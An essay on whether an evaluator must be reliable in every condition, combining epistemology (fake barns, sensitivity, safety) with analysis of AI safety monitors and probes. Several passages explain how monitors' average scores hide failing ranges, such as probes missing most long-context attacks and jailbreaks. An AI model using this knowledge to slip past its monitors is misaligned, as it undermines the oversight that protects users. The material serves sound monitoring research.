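# Must an evaluator be reliable in every condition it will meet, or only in typical ones?

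## What reliability means, and how an average can hide a range of failure

An evaluator is a person, instrument, test or program whose verdicts people use as evidence about something else. Examples include a thermometer, a pregnancy test, a bird-watcher's eyesight and a program that scans messages for fraud. The verdict may be a number, a yes or no, or a belief. Hardly any evaluator works equally well everywhere. Eyesight fails in fog, and a bathroom scale misreads on a thick carpet. Philosophers of knowledge, measurement scientists and, more recently, engineers who build safeguards for AI systems face the question of how heavily failure in some conditions should count against an evaluator that is otherwise right.

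Suppose a car's fuel gauge is accurate from full down to a quarter of a tank and then sticks there. In 2010 Nissan recalled potentially 340,000 pickups and large SUVs because of this fault. According to the recall notice, *Instrument panel fuel gauge* (2010), the gauge typically showed about a quarter of a tank when no fuel was left, so a vehicle could stall on the highway.

Two owners of such a car could disagree in good faith about whether the gauge is reliable. One refuels at half a tank out of habit and has never had a wrong reading. The other drives until the needle nears the bottom. She gets correct readings for hundreds of miles when she doesn't need them, then a wrong one when she has to decide whether to stop. The gauge is right three quarters of the time, averaged over every level of the tank, but that figure describes neither owner's experience. In general terms, they disagree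 about whether an evaluator must be reliable in every condition it will meet or only in typical ones.

### Conditions, rates and thresholds

A condition is a feature of the circumstances, apart from the thing being judged, that may change how well an evaluator works, such as the fog, the carpet, or the length of a document. The failing range is the set of conditions in which the evaluator's verdicts are wrong too often for the way they are used. The definition mentions use because the same error rate can be harmless in one job and ruinous in another. For an instrument, the failing range may also be part of its scale, as with the gauge.

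When an evaluator gives yes-or-no verdicts, two numbers describe its performance. The hit rate is the share of cases with the target property that it flags; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the property that it flags anyway. Most automatic evaluators compute a score for each case and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more target cases but also raises more false alarms, so a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

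Many of the recent examples that have helped clarify this question come from AI monitors, which are systems that watch an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flag some of them. A monitor can be a second language model, but that is expensive. In the Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn that it could double the total cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. A cheaper alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes while reading a prompt.

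Researchers often compare monitors by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen target case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. If an update to the underlying model added the same amount to every score, the AUROC would not change because the cases would stay in the same order, but an unchanged threshold would flag many more harmless prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that released model updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while the AUROC changed little, and that a check on ranking missed most of the damaging updates. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) adds, citing earlier work, that an AUROC of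 0.998 need not mean that a monitor has detected malicious content. The AUROC is also an average over pairs of cases, and a rare condition contributes few pairs, so a monitor can perform badly in that condition without changing the AUROC much.

An evaluator's measured accuracy also depends on where the test cases came from. Machine-learning researchers define accuracy as the probability that a model labels a randomly drawn case correctly, and that case must be drawn from some particular mix. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that statistical learning theory can tell us how far a test result is likely to stray from the true accuracy on that mix, but offers no guarantee for any other. A distribution shift is a difference between the mix on which people built or tested an evaluator and the mix it meets in use. One of their examples is COVID-19. The virus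 mutated, and many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value, so a diagnostic model that relied on those symptoms would have become worse even though the model itself had not changed.

### Correct verdicts and consistent scores

The word "reliability" has a second technical meaning, and an evaluator that fails in some range of conditions can be reliable in one sense but not the other. Psychometricians, who design and study tests of ability and personality, use the word to mean consistency. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe it as the extent to which scores agree over replications of a measurement procedure. In classical test theory, a person's "true score" is the average they would get over such replications, and measurement error is any departure from that average.

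The gauge's needle shows a quarter every time the tank is empty. Its average reading on an empty tank is therefore a quarter, and no reading departs from that average, so the gauge is perfectly reliable there in the psychometrician's sense. Test designers know that a consistent reading can be wrong, and they address this under validity, which concerns whether the scores support the interpretation placed on them. Lee and Harris write that bias can reduce validity but does not affect reliability. If the calculation included the variance of the bias, that variance would count as true variation between people and raise the reliability coefficient.

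Averages can also mislead in psychometrics. The overall standard error of measurement describes the typical scatter of scores for everyone who takes a test. The conditional standard error describes the scatter at one level of ability, and it usually differs between levels. A test may therefore measure middling pupils precisely and the strongest pupils much less precisely, and the overall figure would hide the difference. Even the conditional figure would not reveal the stuck gauge's error, because it measures scatter about the average reading, not the distance from that average to the truth. These figures also can't reflect the effect of a condition that nobody varied. Lee and Harris give the case of an investigator who wants to know how scores would hold up on another day and with other questions, but calculates a reliability coefficient from a single sitting. The data contain no day-to-day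 variation, so the coefficient probably overstates the test's reliability.

Philosophers call a source of belief reliable when it tends to produce true beliefs. Process reliabilism, which Goldman (1979) set out in *What Is Justified Belief?*, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, such as perception, memory or sound reasoning, but not wishful thinking or guesswork. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman declined to say exactly how reliable it must be, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the required share of true beliefs well above one half. In his own example, reliability depends on the viewing conditions. A person who sees a mountain goat at thirty yards has a better justified belief than one who glimpses it far off, because hasty and distant looks go wrong more often.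 *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) gives the usual formulation as a high ratio of true to false beliefs in a "relevant domain of situations", and philosophers dispute which situations belong in that domain. Besides justification, knowledge requires that the belief be true and, on several accounts, that it would not easily have been false.

That domain, the range of evaluation, is the set of actual or possible cases over which we count an evaluator's successes and failures. Global reliability covers all the evaluator's uses, while local reliability covers only cases close to the one at hand. The fuel gauge has a global reliability of three quarters if the tank is equally often at every level. Its local reliability is perfect at half a tank, but just above empty the gauge is worthless.

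"Mostly right" is also ambiguous in another way, which Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, explains using the statistics of classification. It can mean that most flagged cases are target cases (precision), that most unflagged cases are harmless (negative predictive value), that the evaluator flags most target cases (recall, another name for the hit rate), or that it leaves most harmless cases unflagged (specificity). A high value on one of these does not guarantee a high value on the others. Palermos imagines an art collector who wants to be right whenever she judges a painting to be a Picasso. She needs only precision, but if she wants to buy every Picasso there is, she also needs recall. He argues that epistemologists have mostly had precision in mind. Someone who relies on a monitor to stay silent only when all is well depends on both the hit rate and the negative predictive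 value, and failure in one range of cases can ruin the hit rate while the negative predictive value still looks excellent.

### The arithmetic of an average

The overall hit rate follows from the hit rates in the separate conditions by simple counting. Suppose there are N target cases. Write s₁ for the share of them that falls in the first condition and h₁ for the hit rate there, and so on for the other conditions. The first condition then holds s₁N target cases, of which the evaluator flags h₁s₁N. Adding up these products and dividing by N gives

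overall hit rate = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + sₙhₙ

Each condition is weighted by its share of the target cases, not its share of total traffic. Much of the trouble comes from forgetting this.

Suppose a monitor reads a million requests to an AI system, 1,000 of them harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful requests in condition A but only 30% in condition B, which might be very long documents or a language that was scarce in the training data. In both conditions, it raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless requests. Condition B makes up 5% of the traffic but contains 600 of the 1,000 harmful requests.

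| | Condition A | Condition B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful requests | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 380 | 180 | 560 |
| Harmful and missed | 20 | 420 | 440 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9,496 | 494 | 9,990 |
| Unflagged in all | 940,124 | 49,326 | 989,450 |
| Chance that an unflagged request is harmful | 0.002% | 0.85% | 0.044% |

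A developer who weights the two hit rates by traffic gets 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 30%, or 91.75%. The true figure is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 30%, or 56%. The mistake is easy to make because the developer can get each condition's exact share of traffic from logs, but nobody knows how the harmful requests divide, since finding them is the monitor's job. A test set of 1,000 attacks with 50 in the style of B, to match the traffic, would produce the same 91.75%. The error equals the difference between the two hit rates (65 points) times the difference between B's share of harmful requests and its share of traffic (55 points), or 35.75 points. It is zero if the monitor works equally well in both conditions, or if harmful requests divide between the conditions in the same proportions as ordinary traffic.

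Of the 440 misses, 420 are in B. The effect on what a user can conclude when the monitor doesn't flag a request is even larger. Before the monitor reads it, a request in A has a 0.042% chance of being harmful, and if it isn't flagged, that chance falls to about a twentieth of its initial value. In B the chance falls only from 1.2% to 0.85%, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a request is harmless. An unflagged request in B is about 400 times as likely to be harmful as one in A.

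Most of the usual summary figures would not reveal this. The monitor's specificity is 99%, and its negative predictive value is 99.96%. It gives the correct verdict 98.96% of the time, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be correct 99.9% of the time. Precision is only 5.3%, but for an unrelated reason. Harmful requests are so rare that false alarms far outnumber correct ones, even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Precision is much higher in B (27%) than in A (4%) because harmful requests are more common in B. Someone who compared the two conditions by precision would conclude that the monitor works better in B, even though it misses 70% of the harmful requests there.

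The numbers in this example are invented, but published results contain gaps as wide. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, and tested them on nine kinds of prompt. To compare the probes, they combined the nine error rates into a weighted average that counted a false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss rate. A simple linear probe had an average error of 6.18%, but it missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks placed in very long contexts. A more complex attention probe, which gives some parts of the prompt more weight than others, had an average error of 3.53% but still missed 87.88% of the long-context attacks. The weighting is sensible for a company that wants almost never to obstruct an innocent user, and the paper reports all nine rates next to the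 average. But a reader who saw only the average could not tell that the linear probe missed nearly all long-context attacks.

### When an average is enough

Averages can still be useful. A second monitor that catches 56% of harmful requests in both A and B has the same overall hit rate, false-alarm rate and 440 misses as the monitor above. For some purposes, which can be specified, the two are equally good.

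The mix of cases has to be stable. If the share of harmful requests that arrive in B rises from 60% to 90%, the uneven monitor's hit rate drops to 36.5%, while the even one stays at 56%. If the share falls to 20%, the uneven monitor's hit rate rises to 82%. Its overall hit rate can range from 30% to 95% depending on the mix, which the monitor does not control, and only 30% is guaranteed for every mix. The mix may shift because of outside changes, like the mutations of a virus, or because people learn which requests get through and send more of them.

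An average is also a fair summary only if errors do equal damage in every condition. Suppose a miss in B does ten times the damage of a miss in A. Both monitors miss 440 harmful requests, but the uneven one misses 20 in A and 420 in B, which comes to 4,220 units of damage. The even one misses 176 in A and 264 in B, which comes to 2,816. Grote and colleagues say that how serious errors are in a domain determines how much accuracy a model may acceptably lose between training and use. For the driver who runs her tank low, a wrong reading at three quarters would do no harm, but one near empty would end her journey.

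The last requirement is that the user cannot tell the conditions apart. A user who doesn't know whether a request belongs to A or B can do no better than assign the overall 0.044% to every unflagged request. The average is the correct figure for that user, even though it overstates the danger about twentyfold in A and understates it about nineteenfold in B. If the user can tell A from B, using only the average discards information that could guide a decision.

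The value of that information depends on what the user can do with it. A failing range is recognisable if the user can tell which cases fall in it when the verdict is given. Suppose that B is recognisable and that a slower, more expensive check catches every harmful request it examines. Rechecking the 49,326 unflagged requests in B, about 5% of the traffic, recovers 420 of the 440 misses and leaves 20. If B is not recognisable, rechecking the same number of unflagged requests at random recovers about 22, and the user would have to recheck all 989,450 unflagged requests to be sure of finding the 420. The even monitor would still let 176 harmful requests through after a recheck of everything unflagged in B. So the uneven monitor is better when its failing range is recognisable, because the user can recheck the range that contains most of its misses.

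A failing range is also more dangerous when users cannot recognise it. If they cannot tell which condition a case belongs to, they cannot see when the mix of conditions changes, so they have no good way to check whether last year's average still holds. They cannot notice the failures directly either, because a missed harmful request looks exactly like a harmless one.

Recognising a failure requires a sign that is visible at the time and knowledge of what it means. The fuel gauge is wrong only when it reads a quarter, so a driver who has heard of the defect will take that reading to mean "a quarter or less" and stop for fuel, sometimes needlessly. Before the recall, most owners presumably saw the same reading but had no reason to distrust it. The linear probe's failure on long contexts is recognisable in the same way, because a developer can measure the length of each prompt and send the longest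 ones elsewhere. The probe's score can also be a sign. Kramár and colleagues pass prompts with middling scores to a language model and trust the probe at the extremes, which helps with uncertain cases but not with an attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts reworded or padded to slip past a model's safeguards, are harder to identify than long prompts. The same linear probe missed 70.48% of a set of known jailbreaks. They have no outward mark like length, because their writers try to make them look like something else. To sort them from ordinary requests, a developer would need a detector for disguised attacks, and that detector would also fail on some range of inputs.

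## Why knowledge seems to require reliability near the case at hand

A source's average reliability over thousands of uses is little help to someone who has to act on a single verdict today. In the 1970s several philosophers argued that knowledge depends on how the same source would have performed in slightly different circumstances. The best-known example is about a man driving through farmland.

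Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes Henry, who is naming things in the landscape for his son and points out a barn. His eyesight is excellent, the barn is in full view, and he has time to look at it. Most of us would say he knows it is a barn. Goldman then adds that, unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has just arrived and hasn't passed any of them. He is looking at a real barn, but if a façade had stood there, he would have called it a barn too. Goldman expects us to withdraw the claim that Henry knows.

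In both versions of the story, Henry's belief is true, he has the same evidence for it, and the barn causes it. So neither the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief nor the causal theory Goldman had proposed nine years earlier can explain why our judgement changes. Goldman's new explanation is that a person knows something only if he can tell the actual situation apart from every relevant alternative in which his belief would be false. The alternatives are limited to relevant ones because nobody can rule out every logical possibility, such as a demon who feeds us false experiences. The possibility that Henry is looking at a façade becomes relevant when there are façades elsewhere in the district.

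Goldman uses another case to show that his first formulation of this idea was too strict. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field that wolves frequent, and he tends to mistake wolves for dogs. If a wolf had been there instead, he would still have believed he was seeing a dog. But surely he knows that the dachshund is a dog. The wolf would have caused the same belief by looking quite different, without the droopy ears and the sausage shape. Goldman therefore counts only "perceptual equivalents" against knowledge, meaning alternatives that would look the same in every respect that leads the person to the belief. So an evaluator's errors elsewhere count against a particular verdict only if they would come with much the same appearance or reading.

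Not everyone shares Goldman's judgement about Henry. When experimental philosophers put fake-barn stories to members of the public, people still tended to say that the driver knew, though less readily than in ordinary cases. This makes the barn case uncertain evidence about the meaning of "know", but it is better evidence about when to rely on someone. If the district has nine façades for every barn, about nine in ten of the buildings that Henry calls barns there will be façades, whether or not he knew that the first one was a barn, so his son should stop relying on him to identify barns until they leave the district.

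### What has to stay fixed

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, reached a similar view by thinking about instruments. He held that a perceptual belief is knowledge if information causes it, and he defined information strictly. A signal r carries the information that an object s has the property F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k stands for what the receiver already knows. In words, the signal must make it certain that s is F, and the receiver's earlier knowledge must not have made it certain already.

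One of his examples is a fuel gauge, which carries the information that some fuel is left only if the reading makes that certain. By this standard, the sticking gauge in the recalled Nissans carried that information when it read half, but not when it read a quarter, because the tank might then have been empty. What the driver already knows can make up for the defect. If she can work out from her mileage that at least a quarter of a tank remains, she can learn from a reading of a quarter that she has exactly that much.

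Dretske required a signal to give a probability of 1, rather than 0.9 or 0.99, for two reasons. First, if a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from the contents alone that a ball drawn at random is red. Second, when one signal depends on another, the result can miss a lower threshold even if each step meets it. Suppose a gauge makes the fuel level 91% probable, and a display that copies the gauge makes the gauge's reading 91% probable. Each step meets a 90% threshold, but the display might make the fuel level only about 83% probable.

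A real instrument can satisfy this definition only if we treat some conditions as fixed. Dretske gives the example of an instrument that measures a quantity with a pointer on a calibrated scale. Its spring could weaken or break, the electrical resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere. If engineers counted every such possibility as a source of error, they would have to conclude that the pointer carries no information. Instead, they treat the spring and the leads as fixed and ask how closely the pointer follows the quantity against that background, which Dretske calls the "channel conditions". In the same way, we call a refrigerator empty without counting the dust and molecules inside it.

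Possible changes in the channel conditions are what Goldman would call irrelevant alternatives. Dretske concedes that there is an "arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to hold fixed. But the choice is not completely free. An engineer may ignore the remote chance that a sound spring will break, but a driver of one of the recalled cars who assumed that her gauge worked below a quarter was wrong, because the fault was already there.

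Holding the background fixed still leaves ordinary measurement error. Suppes objected in *Probability and Information* that scientists report endless standard errors, and that they want knowledge of quantities such as mass and distance even if it is partial and subject to error. Dretske could reply that a pressure reading of 40 carries the information that the pressure is between 39 and 41. This reply works if the error has a known limit, but not if errors follow a bell curve, the usual statistical model, because then no finite range has a probability of exactly 1.

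### Sensitivity and safety

Other philosophers did not require certainty for knowledge. They proposed two weaker conditions about what would have happened if things had been different. Here B(p) means "the person believes p", and "X □→ Y" means "if X were the case, Y would be the case".

Sensitivity: not-p □→ not-B(p). If p were false, the person would not believe it.

Safety: B(p) □→ p. If the person were to believe p, it would be true.

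The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes sensitivity to Robert Nozick (1981) and safety to Ernest Sosa (1999), Timothy Williamson (2000) and Duncan Pritchard (2005). Philosophers usually explain both through possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. A world is close if little would have had to go differently to bring it about. A belief that p is sensitive if, in the closest worlds where p is false, however distant, the person does not believe p. It is safe if p is true in the close worlds where she believes it in the same way as she actually does.

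The two formulas are contrapositives, so they would be equivalent with an ordinary "if", but they are not equivalent with a counterfactual "if". Henry's belief about the barn fails both tests, while the tests give different results for the fuel gauge.

Suppose an owner who has never heard of the fault sits in her parked car and has only the gauge to go by. Her belief is true in every row of the table.

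| Needle | Fuel in the tank | Her belief | Sensitive? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | "The tank is about half full" | Yes | Yes |
| Half | Half | "The tank is not empty" | No | Yes |
| A quarter | A quarter | "The tank is about a quarter full" | No | No |
| A quarter | A quarter | "The tank is not empty" | No | Yes |
| A quarter | Almost none | "The tank is not empty" | No | No |

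In the first row, the smallest change that would make her belief false is a little more or less fuel. The needle would have moved, and she would have believed something else. In the third row, she could easily have driven another thirty miles before parking. The needle would still have pointed to a quarter, so she would have had the same belief, and it would have been false.

The last two rows differ only in how much fuel is left. When the tank really is a quarter full, she would have to drive a long way before "the tank is not empty" became false, so her belief is safe. As she uses up the fuel, the belief stops being safe some time before it stops being true, even though neither the needle nor the gauge's overall accuracy has changed. Safety thus depends partly on how far the actual case is from one in which the evaluator would mislead its user, and the user may have no way to tell that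 this distance is shrinking.

The failing range is harmless at half a tank for a different reason. A needle that sticks at a quarter never produces a false reading of half, just as a wolf never looks like a dachshund. Distance from the failing condition would matter more if the gauge instead froze at half whenever the temperature fell below −20°C. A correct reading of half would then be safe in July, when such cold is a remote possibility, but unsafe on a January night at −19°C, when a slightly lower temperature could have produced the same reading falsely.

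### Trouble for both conditions

The second row of the table shows why many philosophers prefer safety. When the needle reads half, the owner seems to know that the tank isn't empty. But if it were empty, the needle would read a quarter and she would still believe there was fuel. Her belief is insensitive because of a fault in a part of the scale far from the current reading. Worse, if knowledge requires sensitivity, she can know that the tank is half full but not that it isn't empty, although the second obviously follows from the first. This violates closure, the principle that we can know what we see to follow from things we know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* lists this violation among the main objections to sensitivity.

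In a similar example from Williamson, Smith looks at Jones, who is six foot ten, and believes that Jones is at least six feet tall. Smith might well believe the same if Jones were half an inch short of six feet, so his belief is insensitive. But Smith is a decent judge of height, and he surely knows that Jones is at least six feet tall. Like the owner's belief that the tank isn't empty, Smith's belief is insensitive because of mistakes he would make far from the actual case.

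Defenders of sensitivity reply that we have described the method too broadly. If the owner's method is "going by the gauge", she would still use it with an empty tank and go wrong. If it is "going by a reading of half", she could not use it with an empty tank, so the error there doesn't count. Zhao argues in *Sensitivity, Safety, and Epistemic Closure* that once we account for methods, neither sensitivity nor safety has an advantage on closure. But the verdict then depends on how finely we divide methods, and nothing about the gauge determines how finely to divide them.

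Gardiner and Zaharatos use safety to sort relevant possibilities from irrelevant ones, and sensitivity to describe what it takes to rule a possibility out. For the gauge, this means first asking which fuel levels the tank could easily have had, and then whether the needle would have distinguished them. They connect both conditions to "severe testing" in statistics, the idea that a result supports a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false had it been false.

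A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, but safety alone is too weak a requirement for knowledge. Suppose a fuel gauge is permanently stuck at full in a demonstration car that the dealer tops up every hour. A salesman who reads the gauge believes truly that the tank is full, and his belief is safe, but only because the dealer keeps refilling the tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Kelly Becker showing that an unreliable process can produce a safe belief, and notes that Sosa had already seen a similar problem. Sosa required that the person would hold the belief only if it were true, and also that the belief rest on a reliable indication.

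Sosa later doubted that all knowledge must be safe. He distinguished "animal knowledge", a belief that is true because of the believer's competence, from "reflective knowledge", which also requires a competent grasp of how reliable the belief is. On this view, Henry has animal knowledge of the barn, since good eyesight in good light led him to the truth, but he lacks reflective knowledge. The distinction is useful for assessing Henry's abilities, but a passenger deciding whether to believe his next identification still needs to know about the façades.

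### How close, and how often

None of these accounts specifies exactly which alternatives matter. Goldman asks whether a façade would be a serious possibility for Henry if the only barn façades were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there and was now gone. He leans toward the view that the meaning of "know" does not settle which alternatives are relevant. Speakers tend to take an alternative seriously if it is likely or resembles the actual situation. Students who have just discussed Descartes's demon in a philosophy class may also take more alternatives seriously than they would outside class. If this view is right, two people could agree on all the facts about the landscape and still disagree about whether Henry knows.

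Defenders of safety also disagree about how many errors it permits. Some require the belief to be true in all close worlds, others in nearly all or most. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma that John Greco raised. Someone who drops a rubbish bag down a chute seems to know that it will reach the basement, although a bag might occasionally snag. If this is knowledge, safety must require truth only in most close worlds. But then the holder of one lottery ticket in ten million also knows that her ticket will lose, which most philosophers deny. Pritchard answers that it depends on the chute, and that if a bag could easily snag in it, the person doesn't know.

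The dilemma becomes harder with statistical evidence. A procedure for calculating 95% confidence intervals gives an interval that misses the true value one time in twenty, and usually we can't tell which intervals miss. If safety requires truth in every close world, no single interval can give knowledge, and much of empirical science would not count as knowledge either. If safety allows a few close errors, we have to say how many, which again means setting an error rate, though for cases like this one rather than for all uses of the procedure.

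Standard statistical practice also controls a different error rate from the one that matters for safety. In terms of probability, sensitivity roughly requires a low false-alarm rate, while safety requires high precision, meaning that only a small share of positive verdicts are wrong. The monitor in the earlier worked example had a low false-alarm rate but poor precision, so even a correct flag could easily have been false. Similarly, a researcher who tests a hypothesis at the 5% level limits how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis, but not what share of its rejections are mistaken.

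### From barns to X-rays

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies safety to machine learning. He argues that users should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that high accuracy is not enough to put them in that position. His main example, which follows work by DeGrave and colleagues, is a hospital that trains a model to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The hospital takes its negative images from one public dataset and its positive images from another. The two datasets also differ in the amount of space above the patients' shoulders, and the model learns to use this difference as a clue. The model performs excellently in the hospital's tests.

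Suppose the model correctly diagnoses a patient. It might have given a healthy patient in the same position the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis may be unsafe even though it is right. DeGrave and colleagues tested for this by creating images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the model did worse on them. Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to reveal this weakness. A model that distinguishes gulls from warblers by detecting water could usually be right in the wild, because gulls usually have water behind them, but it would classify a warbler beside a pond as a gull.

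Safety does not require a model to ignore every irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh imagines a model that receives two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and has to report the value of x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if z is above 0.5 and "0" otherwise. Since z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, the model is right in all four cases. Yet an analysis of what influenced the calculation would identify y, which is irrelevant. Evidence that a model uses an odd feature is therefore a reason to look for cases in which it would go wrong, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

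His other medical example shows how the same verdict from the same model can be safe in one hospital and unsafe in another. Suppose a Covid detector flags every patient who has Covid or SARS, and nobody else. The first hospital tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have Covid and one has SARS. The detector flags 101 people and is wrong about one. The second hospital also tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have Covid and 50 have SARS. There the detector flags 150 people and is wrong about 50. Its verdicts are still correct for 95% of the patients, but a third of its Covid diagnoses are false. Vandenburgh would call every Covid diagnosis in the second hospital unsafe, including the 100 correct ones, because each of those patients could easily have been a SARS patient with the same result. The negative verdicts are safe in both hospitals because they are never wrong.

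The SARS patients correspond to the façades. To say when they are close enough to matter, Vandenburgh treats the patient as a random draw from the local population. An alternative is close if its probability, given the detector's verdict, exceeds some threshold. In these figures, the probability that a flagged patient has SARS is about 1% in the first hospital and 33% in the second. A hospital could estimate closeness defined this way, but the definition brings back the lottery problem, since a ticket's chance of winning would fall below any sensible threshold. The hospital would also have to choose the threshold, presumably by considering the consequences of a wrong diagnosis.

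### Similar inputs and close worlds

Machine-learning researchers already have measures of distance between inputs. For example, they can compare two images pixel by pixel and average the differences. Vandenburgh denies that closeness by this measure matches closeness between worlds. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, the world would have been almost the same, but many of the pixels in her X-ray would have changed. In an extreme case, shifting a row of alternating black and white pixels by one place changes every pixel inside the row from black to white or from white to black. If the two kinds of closeness did match, developers could test a model's safety by making small changes to its inputs.

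Vandenburgh's second example counts against any measure that compares only images, even one that improves on comparing pixels by allowing for movement. In one world, a Covid patient's X-ray produces a certain image. In another, the patient is healthy, and a hacker has altered the hospital's records to contain exactly the same image. Any such measure must put these worlds at distance zero, even though a great deal would have to be different for the second to come about.

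The barn case strengthens his argument. From the road, a barn and a façade can also produce the same image, and in Henry's district the two possibilities are close. So the distance between two images can be zero whether the worlds that produce them are close or far apart. The hacker and the façades differ in how easily each could have occurred, and no image contains that information. Small changes to pixels are still a useful test where such changes happen, as with electrical noise in a scanner.

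The mismatch also affects how to judge adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input, perhaps imperceptibly, to produce a wrong output. Researchers have changed an image classifier's answer by altering a single pixel. Vandenburgh argues that a model can provide knowledge without resisting every such attack. People can't always spot a skilled liar or a mule painted as a zebra, but they can still learn from testimony and visits to the zoo because such tricks are usually remote possibilities. On his view, attacks matter only if they are likely where people use the model. A hospital may be able to prevent them by controlling who can submit images. He acknowledges that this won't work for a social media bot detector, because anyone can submit inputs and bot operators have good reason to improve their attacks.

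He draws the same conclusion about distribution shifts in general, that a model needs to withstand only the shifts its users expect in deployment. That is sensible advice for a developer, who can only prepare for changes she has thought of. But whether a belief counts as knowledge doesn't depend on which changes people expect. Henry didn't expect any façades, and his belief was still unsafe. If SARS patients began arriving at a hospital where no one had heard of the disease, the hospital's Covid diagnoses would become unsafe too.

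## Which cases settle whether a belief is justified

Knowledge requires safety, but justification requires less. According to process reliabilism, a nurse who trusts a well-tested thermometer is justified in her belief about a patient's temperature if a reliable process produced that belief. To apply the theory, we have to decide whether the process was trusting thermometers, trusting this thermometer, or trusting it on a restless child. We then have to decide which uses of that process to include when we count its successes and failures.

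In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) asked how to identify the process that produced a belief. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. Reliability is a tendency, so only something repeatable can have it. The events in Smith's eyes and brain happened once, but they belong to many repeatable types. Smith formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She recognised a maple from the characteristic look of its leaves, which is more reliable. She also identified a tree's species through a solid obstruction, the window pane, and identifying trees through solid obstructions is usually unreliable. The generality problem is that reliabilism cannot determine whether Smith's belief is justified until reliabilists say which type counts.

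Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution. It must follow a general rule, because without one anyone could pick a type for each case to suit their intuitions. The reliability of the types it selects must plausibly match how justified the beliefs are. And it must not covertly bring in a rival theory, as it would if the only types were "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". They thought the prospects for such a rule were "worse than bleak".

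Suppose someone found the rule anyway, and it selected "believing this gauge" for a car owner whose fuel gauge sticks. We would still have to choose whether to measure reliability over the readings she actually takes, which are all correct if she always refuels at half a tank, or over the gauge's readings across the whole tank. Conee and Feldman treat this choice as a separate task for reliabilists. Buijsman (2023) argues in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* that most reliabilists have counted too many cases.

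### Actual uses, normal conditions and other worlds

When Goldman introduced process reliabilism in 1979, he left open whether reliability meant a long-run frequency in the actual world or a propensity, which also covers what a process would do in merely possible cases. Thirty years later he favoured the actual world. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, quotes him as proposing that we work out a process's share of true beliefs in the actual world and apply that score in every other possible world.

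In a well-known objection, a demon deceives people about everything around them, though their experiences are exactly like ours. Their eyesight almost never gives them a true belief, yet they seem as justified as we are in trusting it. Applying the score eyesight earned in our world helps with this objection, because the victims then count as justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal by Juan Comesaña, who thinks that "she is justified" has two readings. The process must be reliable in our world on the first reading and in hers on the second. The demon's victims are justified only on the first.

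Counting actual uses is attractive because we can inspect some of the record, but that record may depend heavily on luck. If the gauge's few readings all happened to be taken when the fuel was in the upper part of the tank, its perfect record would, by this standard, justify the owner in believing it on the day she is late and it shows a quarter.

In 1986 Goldman preferred to count performance in normal worlds, meaning possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. William Alston's test, which Conee and Feldman adopt, is whether the process would yield mostly truths over "a wide range of situations of the sort we typically encounter". Both approaches include situations nobody has encountered, so a short run of luck can't make a process reliable, and both exclude scenarios in which a demon deceives us.

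On Peter Graham's view, we should judge a process such as eyesight in its normal conditions, which are those in which it acquired the function of producing true beliefs through natural selection or learning. Some birds, for example, recognise mates by the colour of their beaks. A researcher could repeatedly fool them with painted cardboard, but cardboard was not part of the conditions in which the method evolved, so these mistakes would not count against it. Jarrett Leplin also appeals to normal conditions but sets a stricter standard. For him, a reliable method would never produce a false belief in those conditions.

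Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, count performance across a much wider range of cases, spanning many possible worlds. They later specified these as worlds where experience would be much like ours. To argue for this, they describe two characters in a district full of barn façades, where every yellow building happens to be a real barn.

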